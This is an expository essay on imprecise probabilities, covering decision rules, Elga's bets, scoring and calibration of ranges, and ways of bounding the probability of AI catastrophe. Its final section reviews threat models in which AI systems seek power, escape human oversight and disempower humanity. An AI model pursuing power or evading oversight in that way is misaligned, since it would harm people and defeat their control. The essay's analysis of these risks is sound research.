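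In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms. Expected utility theory assumes that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option never reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this assumption only for cases where the third option has a guaranteed outcome, and added that people may like to hedge. For example, someone who values a bet on blue and a bet on yellow equally may prefer to toss a fair coin between them, because the chance of winning is then 1/3 whatever the urn contains. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy their axioms chooses as if by the worst-case rule, applied to some set of probabilities. Choosing by the worst-case rule can therefore be consistent, in the sense of following a fixed set of axioms. The theorem doesn't determine how wide the set of probabilities should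 be.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another explanation for the urn choices. People learn to avoid bets with unknown odds because, in ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may know more than they do or may have rigged it. If the preference comes from this habit, it is a poor guide to risks that nobody can rig, such as earthquakes. The pattern is also less common in some experiments than textbooks suggest. The philosopher Katie Steele points out that ranges justify the pattern only for people whose opinion is indeterminate. Someone who has a single probability for blue but can't say what it is has made a mistake in one of the two choices.

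### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no perfectly rational person would assign a range of probabilities to an event, but first uses an example to show why ranges are attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how probable it is that the next thing will be toothpaste.

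Suppose someone's range for toothpaste is 10–80%. They care only about money and value each dollar equally. They know that they will be offered bet A and then immediately bet B, and that they will learn nothing relevant in between.

| | Toothpaste | Something else | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
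| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Someone with a point probability always accepts at least one bet, because A is attractive below 60% and B is attractive above 40%. For someone with the range, each bet could be good or bad, so maximality and E-admissibility permit them to refuse A and then refuse B. They would then end up with nothing, when accepting both bets would have guaranteed them $5.

The argument resembles de Finetti and Savage's example of the 200 tickets, which failed because a coherent person would combine tickets into pairs with a guaranteed gain. Elga's version is harder to answer because the bets are offered one after the other, so a person who has refused A can no longer combine it with B.

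Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. A person who did this would value a ticket paying $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45, but if the evidence can't justify a precise probability, it is hard to see how it could justify a precise price. Under another repair, refusing A narrows the person's range to 60–80%, so they accept B. But refusing a bet is no more evidence about toothpaste than putting on a raincoat is evidence of rain. A third repair is that anyone who refuses A should plan to accept B and keep to the plan. Elga replies that B has the same consequences whether or not A came before it, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. He makes the same objection to a rule that allows refusing either bet but forbids refusing both.

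However, the worst-case rule avoids the problem if the person thinks ahead, as Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If they have accepted A, they will accept B, because both bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has an expected value of −$5 in the worst case. If they have refused A, they will refuse B, because its expected value is −$7.50 in the worst case. They can work this out before the first offer, so they know that accepting A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, and they accept both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, was among those who defended ranges with a rule of this kind. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the worst-case rule escapes his argument.

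Mahtani objects that this defence requires people to predict their own later choices. She thinks unstable betting is a typical sign of an imprecise probability. A person might agree on a whim to pay $0.45 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant New Year's Day, but could as easily have refused. Such a person can't know, when offered the first bet, whether they will accept the second. Her objection is strong against the claim that the worst-case rule describes how people behave, but weaker against an organisation that adopts the rule as a written procedure, because the procedure makes its later choices predictable.

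Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend the more permissive rules. They argue that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong, and that a rule may legitimately let someone refuse both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a parallel argument would show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong a conclusion. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law might also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than another series would have.

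Permissive rules allow a person who decides one step at a time to refuse both bets, even though accepting both is better whatever comes out of the bag. If the person had to choose a complete plan at the start, all six rules would exclude refusing both. A regulator who faces a series of related decisions can therefore avoid the problem by judging them together as a policy and then keeping to that policy. Philosophers who defend "resolute choice" hold that keeping to a plan can be rational even when it no longer serves a person's aims at the time. Elga finds this mysterious for a person who cares only about money, but public bodies usually have other reasons to keep to a published policy.

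### Paying to avoid information

The worst-case rule has a different problem with choices over time. In the coin and boxing match example, someone who follows this rule would pay €0.45 for the €1 bet on heads before the witness's report but would refuse it afterwards, whatever the report was. If they foresee this, they should be willing to pay almost €0.05 to avoid hearing the witness, because the bet's expected profit before the report is €0.05.

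Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that I. J. Good's result about the value of free information doesn't hold under the plausible decision rules for imprecise probabilities. They prefer rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that sometimes require them to avoid it, which favours maximality over the worst-case rule. But a regulator can't conclude from a permissive rule that a free study is worth reading. Defenders of ranges have to accept that or find another reason to value evidence.

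Permissive rules also leave decisions unmade. Maximality ruled out none of the three options in the table, and the philosopher Jon Williamson has argued that such indecision counts against using ranges. A common reply is that the evidence doesn't settle the choice, and that a rule should make that clear. But the regulator still has to choose. Isaac Levi, who developed E-admissibility, proposed rejecting every option that isn't E-admissible, then choosing among the rest by further conditions that depend on the decision maker's values. A regulator whose further condition was to avoid the worst result would choose full precaution.

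### Higher stakes, wider ranges

All the rules so far take the range as given. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, argue that the appropriate range depends on the decision. They compare building a nuclear plant near a town with getting on a bus without a ticket. Each has a small, imprecise probability of a bad outcome. Suppose an accident is 100,000 times worse than a fine, and the benefits of nuclear power are 100,000 times greater than those of a free ride. Expected utility and the worst-case rule then give the same answer in both cases, because multiplying every gain and loss by the same number doesn't change which option comes out best. Many people would still want to be more careful about the plant.

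Their solution uses a model by Brian Hill, one of the three. The assessors supply a series of sets of probabilities, each inside the next, instead of a single set. They have more confidence in the larger sets because these are less likely to leave out the right answer. The decision maker judges how much is at stake and decides how much confidence that requires. The decision maker then applies a rule such as maximin to the smallest set that reaches this level of confidence.

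Suppose the regulator's assessors have medium confidence that the probability of the catastrophe is 2–8%, and high confidence that it is 1–30%. The table gives the highest expected loss of each option.

| Confidence required | Range | Do nothing | Partial measure | Full precaution | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2–8% | 8 | 9.7 | 10 | Do nothing |
| High | 1–30% | 30 | 18.5 | 10 | Full precaution |

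If the losses were only a few euros, medium confidence might be enough, and nobody would pay for the precaution. The decision maker would probably want high confidence if billions were at stake, and would then buy the precaution.

The model requires only a ranking of confidence levels, not numerical values. This suits the IPCC, whose authors qualify their probabilities with terms such as "medium confidence" or "high confidence", depending on how much evidence they have and how well it agrees. Other models give each probability distribution a numerical weight. But someone who can't defend a precise probability is unlikely to find precise weights easier to defend, and averaging the distributions by weight would turn the set back into a point probability.

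Bradley, Helgeson and Hill illustrate the idea with climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's experts had medium confidence that the probability of more than 6°C was at most 10%. In an invented reconstruction of their opinions, they also had high confidence that it was at most 20%. The IPCC normally publishes a probability at only one confidence level. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill recommend publishing more than one where the evidence allows it, because planners with much to lose may need the 20% bound and others may not.

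Hill's model also has the advantage of separating facts from values. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, the width of the set reflects both what the experts know and how cautious somebody wants to be. In Hill's model, the experts supply only the nested sets, and the people who make or are affected by the decision supply the stakes and the degree of caution. Similarly, EFSA's assessors state how uncertain they are, and risk managers decide what to do about it. An assessor who quietly raises "at most 5%" to "at most 15%" to be on the safe side has therefore taken over part of the manager's job. Managers can tell assessors at the start which break-even probability matters and how much confidence they need, so that assessors don't spend months narrowing a range that is already narrow enough for the decision.

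Zanetti's proposal for engineering risk assessment extends this approach to natural hazards. Experts would directly state how confident they are in different ranges for how often an earthquake of a given strength occurs, instead of averaging several models with precise weights.

This approach has practical difficulties. "High confidence" may mean different things to two groups of experts, and Bradley, Helgeson and Hill admit that there is no standard scale for it. The stakes can also depend on how decisions are grouped. A regulator who considers a hundred small plants one at a time might use the 2–8% range for each and require no precautions, but a single decision about all hundred would call for the 1–30% range and full precautions at every plant.

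### When a wide range permits almost anything

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. On these figures, anyone who wants to do the most good should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

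But the figures leave out almost all the consequences. Saving children's lives may make a population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies have found conflicting results. A larger population might damage the environment or speed up innovation. Either could slightly change the probability of human extinction, and a slight change matters a great deal if the future could contain an enormous number of people. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, a reduction of one in 10¹⁶ is worth at least one life.

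Suppose, for illustration, that a donor thinks saving one life through bed nets could also raise or lower the probability of extinction, by enough to lose or save up to ten lives in expectation, and can't narrow the range any further. The total effect then lies between −9 and +11 lives. If granting a wish counts as roughly zero, the nets could be better or worse than the wish, so maximality permits the donor to give to either charity. Mogensen expects the same result for many other comparisons, including those with projects that aim to reduce extinction risk directly, because there is so little evidence of their long-term effects.

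E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are two options, but it may rule out granting a wish when there are more. For every probability distribution under which bed nets do harm, there might be another project that addresses that harm and does more good than granting a wish. For example, if a donor's worry is that bed nets lead to harmful population growth, family planning would presumably do more good than either charity. Mogensen isn't sure that suitable projects exist, since other projects also have unknown side effects.

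He can't prove that a rational person's range must be wide enough to produce this result, and he relies on the intuition that it should be. He claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, are right, but he can't find a decision theory that supports those recommendations and adequately accounts for the uncertainty. The worst-case rule would usually give a definite answer, but he thinks rationality can't require so much pessimism.

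*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that maximality gives too much influence to distributions at the edge of the set. The post argues that one extreme distribution can change the verdict, even though its inclusion may be arbitrary because there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible distributions. In the regulator's table, maximality permits only doing nothing when the range is 1–9%, but permits all three options when the range is 1–11%. Full precaution is then permitted even though it is better than doing nothing by only 1 at 11% and worse by 9 at 1%, because maximality ignores the sizes of these differences. Hill's nested sets reduce the problem, because assessors can put 9% and 11% at different levels of confidence instead of declaring one possible and the other impossible, but the decision maker still has to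 choose a level.

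## Checking bounded forecasts and how readers understand them

A decision-maker who relies on bounds needs to know whose bounds to trust. The usual way to check point probabilities is to score past forecasts against what happened. Under the standard scores, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Ranges are harder to score because no ordinary score gives forecasters the same incentive to report the range they believe.

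### Scoring a point probability

The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a batch of food has a 10% chance of being contaminated.

| Reported probability | Penalty if clean | Penalty if contaminated | Expected penalty |
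|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.1000 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0900 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.1000 |

In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p, and only then. A score with this property is *strictly proper*. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and x, the same forecaster would expect 0.18 from reporting 10% and only 0.10 from reporting 0%, and so would do best to deny the risk.

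The easiest way to score a range is to replace it with a single number. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, an older paper that went online in 2013, did this for a medical expert system by applying the Brier score to the midpoints of the stated ranges. Under this method, a forecast of "at most 10%" is scored as 5%, a number the forecaster never stated, and gets the same score as 4–6% or exactly 5%. A range of 0–100% is scored as 50%.

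### Why ranges have no strictly proper score

A strictly proper score for ranges would have to give the honest range an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every probability in that range, and strictly better under at least one. The Brier score illustrates why no score can do this.

A forecast of a yes/no event receives one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the event. The expected penalty for an honest point forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is a curve that passes through 0 at 0%, 0.0475 at 5% and 0.09 at 10%. If an honest forecast of 0–10% is to do at least as well as a point forecast at both ends of the range, its line can be no higher than 0 at 0% and 0.09 at 10%, and therefore no higher than 0.045 at 5%. Someone whose probability is exactly 5% then expects a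 lower penalty from claiming 0–10% than from forecasting 5%. Raising the line enough to prevent this gives a point forecast a lower expected penalty than the range at one or both ends.

De Finetti had two tests of coherence: prices should avoid a sure loss, and no rival forecast should get a better Brier score whatever happens. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried to extend the second test to forecasts with separate lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they proved that no strictly proper scoring rule for such forecasts can give a single real-number score that changes continuously with the forecast. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, restate the impossibility for credal sets and add that any scoring rule under which honesty never looks worse than misreporting must give every forecast the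 same score.

### Schoenfield's argument from accuracy

Elga's two bets were meant to show that ranges lead to bad decisions. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, asks instead whether ranges can bring anyone's beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce and others hold that your opinion should then be the whole range, and that settling on 50% would go beyond your evidence. Schoenfield makes three assumptions about any numerical measure of accuracy:

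- It treats point probabilities in the usual way. Certainty in a truth scores 1, certainty in a falsehood scores 0, and a small change in probability makes a small change in accuracy.
- Ranges also score between 0 and 1.
- No opinion that obeys the laws of probability, precise or imprecise, has a rival that is at least as accurate whatever happens and more accurate in some case.

If accuracy is 1 minus the Brier penalty, a probability of 50% scores 0.75 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Suppose the range 5–95% also scores 0.75 on heads. If the range scored 0.70 on tails, 50% would be better on tails and just as good on heads, which the third assumption rules out. If the range scored 0.80 on tails, it would beat 50% in the same way, so it must score 0.75 on tails too. The same reasoning works for any range, including "at most 5%". As a point probability of heads rises from 0 to 100%,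 its accuracy on heads passes through every value from 0 to 1, so some point probability matches the range on heads and must then match it on tails.

A range is therefore never more accurate than the best-matched point, so a concern for accuracy can't oblige anyone to adopt a range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem against Joyce, who holds both that accuracy is what makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. Joyce's way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that accuracy has to be a single number.

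Schoenfield rules out this response for ranges centred on 50%, using an argument that doesn't score accuracy numerically. Such a range is the same for heads as for tails, so it should be equally accurate however the coin lands, and so should a probability of 50%. If the range were more accurate than 50% on heads, it would also be more accurate on tails, and 50% would be a bad opinion even about a fair coin. By the same reasoning, 50% can't be more accurate than the range. People who care only about accuracy therefore don't have to believe 50%, even when they know the coin is fair. Schoenfield concludes that people who judge beliefs by accuracy alone should either reject these ranges altogether or give up the principle that beliefs should match known chances.

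One could object that a single toss is too small a test, but a careful precise Bayesian can avoid overconfidence about many tosses, as can a person with the full range. Someone who gives heads 50% on each of 100 tosses, and treats the tosses as independent, is 96% sure of seeing between 40 and 60 heads. That confidence is badly misplaced if the coin's chance of heads is really 90%. Spreading probability evenly over chances of heads from 5% to 95% still gives 50% for each toss, but only about 23% for 40 to 60 heads.

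Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that if a point probability and a range tied in accuracy, it would be rational to switch back and forth between them without learning anything. They propose a different accuracy-based account, on which moving from a point to a range without a reason is always irrational, but moving from a range to a point can be rational.

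These theorems probably shouldn't worry a risk assessor much. The assessor says "at most 5%" because the evidence doesn't single out a number, and the theorems don't supply one. But they do remove one defence of ranges, which is that people who use them will be closer to the truth.

### Scores that also penalise vagueness

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes a score for ranges that public health forecasters already use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, modelling teams sent ranges for cases, hospital admissions and deaths to a forecasting hub that the US Centers for Disease Control funded. By November 2021 the hub was building its combined forecast from the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. For a range from l to u and a true value x, the *interval score* is

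(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from x to the range, or zero if x is inside it).

With α at 10%, a forecast of 800–1,200 admissions gets a penalty of 400 if the true number is 1,000. If the true number is 1,250, the penalty is 400 + 20 × 50 = 1,400. A very wide range is unlikely to miss the true number, but its width alone gives it a large penalty.

This works because the number of admissions is eventually known. We never learn the probability of a one-off event, and using its outcome (0 or 1) instead gives absurd results. With α at 10%, someone who believes an event has a 3% probability gets the best expected score by reporting 0–0%, while someone who believes it has a 6% probability does best by reporting 0–100%.

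Konek's own proposal treats the two ends of a range as buying and selling prices, as Walley did. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster may turn out to have accepted trades that lost money or turned down trades that would have made money. The score adds up both kinds of error over all possible gambles. A forecaster who gives a range of 0–100% accepts no losing trades but misses every profitable one, so the score penalizes vagueness.

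Konek shows that if losses and missed gains count equally, someone with a point probability expects it to score better than any range. A range can therefore be the better report only if losses count for more, but then people with precise opinions will report ranges too. In a simplified version with a €1 bet on one event, where all prices from €0 to €1 matter equally and losses count double, someone who believes exactly 5% does best by reporting about 2.6–9.5%. A reader couldn't tell this forecaster from one whose opinion really was imprecise, as the impossibility theorems predict. Konek aims for something weaker than strict propriety, namely that for each coherent set of bounds there is at least one score under which no rival does at least as well in every case and better in one. The 2023 paper partly achieves this. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* reaches the compatible conclusion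 that only some accuracy measures, paired with some decision rules, recommend imprecision.

Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person announces how they will turn a range into a decision, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. If they announce the worst-case rule, the forecaster loses nothing by being honest, but a different report can pay just as well. In the regulator's choice from the previous section, a forecaster who believed 1–30% could report just 30%, because the decision would be the same.

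So the decision-maker keeps the exact rule secret and publishes only the odds of using each possible rule. Suppose the loss is the Brier penalty, and the decision-maker draws a random weight w after receiving the range, then acts on (1 − w) × lower end + w × upper end. For a range of 2–10%, a weight of 0.25 gives 4% and 0.75 gives 8%. Since any weight might come up, a forecaster who misstates either end expects a worse result. Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme is strictly proper when every weight is possible and every probability has a unique best action.

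The scheme requires forecasters to judge their own prospects with the same randomly drawn weights as the decision-maker, even if they have no grounds for weighting one end of the range against the other. It also needs a decision in which different forecasts can lead to different actions. If the only choice is between doing nothing and a precaution that breaks even at 10%, forecasts of 12–20% and 15–30% always lead to the same action, so the payment can't distinguish them.

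### What 200 forecasts can show

A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. Suppose an agency has issued 200 statements that "the probability of this event is at most 5%", about 200 unrelated events. If all the statements are right, the expected number of events that happen is at most 10. The actual number will vary by chance. The table gives the probability of reaching various totals if every event had a probability of exactly 5%, the highest the statements allow.

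| Events among the 200 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 11 | 42% |
| 15 | 8% |
| 16 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

Eleven events would be consistent with the agency's forecasts. Sixteen would count as evidence against them at the usual 5% significance level, and 20 would be hard to attribute to chance. The check isn't very sensitive, because if the events really had a probability of 8% each, there would still be fewer than 16 nearly half the time.

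A low total can't count against a forecast of "at most 5%". Zero events out of 200 is consistent with it, even if the agency could have said "at most 1%". If the agency had instead said "2% to 5%" each time, zero events would have had a probability of at most 1.8%, which would be evidence against the lower limit. No total could count against a forecaster who always says 0–100%. Anyone who compares forecasters by how often their bounds hold should therefore also look at how wide the bounds are.

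The count also tests only the average probability. Suppose 150 of the events were practically impossible and the other 50 each had a probability of 20%. The expected total would still be 10, and the agency would probably pass even though a quarter of its statements were wrong by a factor of four. Grouping the statements by subject before looking at the outcomes makes such errors easier to detect.

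Independence matters even more. If all 200 events depend on one cause that has a 5% probability, all 200 happen together with a probability of 5%, even though each "at most 5%" statement is correct. If we don't know how the events depend on each other, we can reject the agency's forecasts at the usual 5% significance level only if all 200 events happen.

### A single event

A forecast about an event that will never recur can't be checked by counting how often the event happens. If the event happens, it doesn't refute "at most 5%" or a point forecast of 3%, because both allowed for it, but it does favour a rival forecast of 50% over either of them by at least 10 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, it favours a forecast of 5% over one of 50% by only 1.9 to 1, and 3% over 5% by 1.02 to 1, which is practically no evidence. A Brier score for the single forecast is easy to calculate but mostly reflects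 luck.

Point forecasts therefore lose much of their advantage for one-off events, including the AI catastrophes discussed in later sections. An outsider can check only the forecaster's record on other questions, and must then judge whether that record carries over.

### What readers make of a range

Readers can misunderstand even a well-supported bound. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the probability of harm is above 3%, and the assessors report "at most 5%". A reader who treats this as 2.5%, the midpoint, will reject the precaution, while one who treats it as 5%, the worst case, will take it. The builders of the medical expert system chose the midpoint deliberately, so the habit isn't limited to laypeople.

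EFSA studied its own audiences before publishing its communication guidance in 2019. Hart and colleagues report that it commissioned a focus group study in 2016 and ran a multilingual online survey in 2017. The studies examined whether people found information about uncertainty useful, how language, culture and profession affected their reactions, and how well they understood, or how much they liked, messages expressing four types of uncertainty. Hart and colleagues acknowledge limitations in the design and execution of both studies and use the results cautiously. A reader may also like a message without understanding it, for example preferring "at most 5%" because it sounds like a firm 5%.

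EFSA's guidance covers eight ways of expressing uncertainty. The papers its working group selected had examples of six, including ranges of probability, but none of an inconclusive assessment, which EFSA's assessors must report when their bound is 0–100%. Where evidence was missing, the working group relied on its own judgement and reasoning.

Hart and colleagues called the communication of uncertainty to non-scientists under-researched. They asked for studies, with risk managers among the participants, of whether people understand subjective probabilities and whether different formats lead to different decisions. A direct test of bounds would randomly assign readers to see "3%", "at most 5%" or "1% to 5%" for the same risk, then ask how probable they think it is, how much they trust the source and what they would do. Focus groups can reveal misreadings but can't measure how much the wording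 changes people's beliefs.

Assessors can reduce the danger without waiting for such results by reporting whether the whole range lies on one side of the break-even probability. If a precaution breaks even at 3%, they would state that "at most 5%" doesn't determine whether the precaution is worth taking.

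## Methods for bounding the probability of AI catastrophe

Nobody can bound the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting trials, because it would be a one-off event with no record of comparable events. The harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues don't bound this probability either, because they concern a single AI system's next action or its training. Assessors have to build a range from arguments about what might happen or from what experts say.

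### A chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assesses one route to catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It divides the route into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability, given those above |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
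| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking systems that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

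Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, to estimate the probability that all six are true at about 5%. He called the figure "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Carlsmith describes estimates of this kind as lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. The premises also leave out catastrophes that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as AI empowering the wrong people.

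However, the 5% is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right, and they are his best guesses. An assessor who wants a firmer lower bound has to use the lowest value they can defend for each premise. Suppose they can defend a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for each of six premises. Then the product lies between

0.6⁶ ≈ 5% and 0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

The upper end of each premise's range is a third higher than the lower end, but the upper end of the result is more than five times its lower end. Carlsmith's own high-end inputs gave about 40%. When he sampled the inputs from distributions instead, the range of results became narrower, but he notes that this missed some of the correlations between premises.

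The 5% in this example is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe by any route, because other routes can only add to it. But the 26% is an upper bound for this route only, so the range for catastrophe is 5–100% unless the assessor can also bound the other routes. If the other routes together have a probability of at most 10%, the range is 5–36%.

Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises can also give too low a result, for two reasons. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may give the later ones too low a probability. People may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case each extra premise lowers the product too much. For example, ten premises that each deserve 99% give a product of 90%, but someone who never goes above 90% would get at most 35%. A product that is too low still gives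 a valid lower bound, though a weak one, but it can make an upper bound false.

As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't think this removes the danger, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Using fewer premises can also hide how many separate things must happen.

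A lower bound fails if even one input is too high. If 60% is right for five of the premises but the sixth should be only 20%, the true product is 1.6%, a third of what the assessor reported.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite question: how might humanity survive? They give four answers.

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
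- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

If these are the only ways to survive, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. The probability of that is again a product of conditional probabilities. The paper illustrates the calculation with imaginary assessors. Each percentage in the table's middle columns is the chance that a story succeeds if the stories to its left have failed.

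| Assessor | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story but by a factor of 6,561 on the result.

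Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the strong optimist is overconfident, because each story faces a serious obstacle. Money and talent are flowing into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by continuing the research. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as the systems became more powerful. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

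The same arithmetic shows what a conclusion of "at most 5%" requires. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment or oversight must succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases. If the assessor can justify only a 10% chance for each plateau, that requirement rises to about 94%. With four equally promising stories, each would need at least a 53% chance of success.

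### Working from both ends

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes combining the two approaches. Someone who lists ways to survive may overlook some, and so overestimate the risk. Someone who lists ways for AI to cause a catastrophe may also overlook some, and so underestimate it. He therefore uses survival stories for an upper bound and arguments for catastrophe for a lower bound:

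P(a listed catastrophe happens) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(every listed survival story fails).

Suppose an assessor can defend a probability of at least 10% for each of the two plateau stories, 40% for alignment and 30% for oversight, each given that the earlier stories have failed. The probability that all four fail, and so the probability of catastrophe, is then at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 34%. If the assessor also gives each of the six premises in the chain a probability of at least 0.6, given the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe is at least 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%, which makes the range 5–34%.

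An argument for a second kind of catastrophe can raise the lower limit. If the probability of catastrophic misuse is at least 3% *given that* no AI takeover happens, the lower limit rises from 5% to 5% + 0.95 × 3%, or about 8%. If the 3% doesn't assume that no takeover happens, catastrophic misuse might occur only alongside a takeover, so the lower limit stays at 5%.

Dung's example of an overlooked survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. This could happen even if all the systems had bad goals and people had no control over them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had treated such a stalemate as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that even if the definition of oversight includes the stalemate, assessors who don't think about it will underestimate the chance that oversight succeeds.

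He rejects a catch-all story, "humanity survives in some other way", for a similar reason, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Someone working with bounds can include the catch-all by giving it the vacuous range of 0–100%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% then becomes 0–6.25%, which is why survival stories yield only an "at most" statement.

In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound, and are happy to add the world of many AI systems as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The friend could have some other reason, but probably won't. People know the usual reasons for missing a party from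 experience, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI, so it is harder to know whether the list of survival stories is nearly complete.

The larger weakness is that the probabilities being multiplied may be wrong. Suppose the moderate optimist gives alignment a 50% chance when the right figure is 20%. The probability that all four stories fail is then 10%. Suppose also that the optimist has overlooked a fifth story that would save humanity in 30% of those cases. The true probability of catastrophe is then 7%, still above the "upper bound" of 6.25%. Overlooking a story raised the estimate, as Dung says it should, but overconfidence about alignment lowered it by more.

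Each survival story must also end in survival. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of a race to build AI, without ever building a powerful system. If scientific barriers would have stopped AI anyway, the technical plateau story holds, but the war still happens. If an assessor counts such a war as an AI catastrophe, the survival-story estimate of catastrophe is too low because it omits the war. The upper bound therefore covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI systems.

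### When the bounds cross

Dung points out that the two estimates can also be used to check each other. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong. In the theory of lower previsions, anyone who accepted both bounds would be open to a sure loss.

Using Carlsmith's original 5% as a lower bound and the moderate optimist's 6.25% as an upper bound gives a range of 5–6.25%. This is implausibly narrow for such a speculative question because both figures come from point probabilities, not from the lowest or highest values anyone could defend. If Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% replaces the 5%, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. One person couldn't consistently hold both views, but if the bounds come from two people, the crossing shows only that they disagree.

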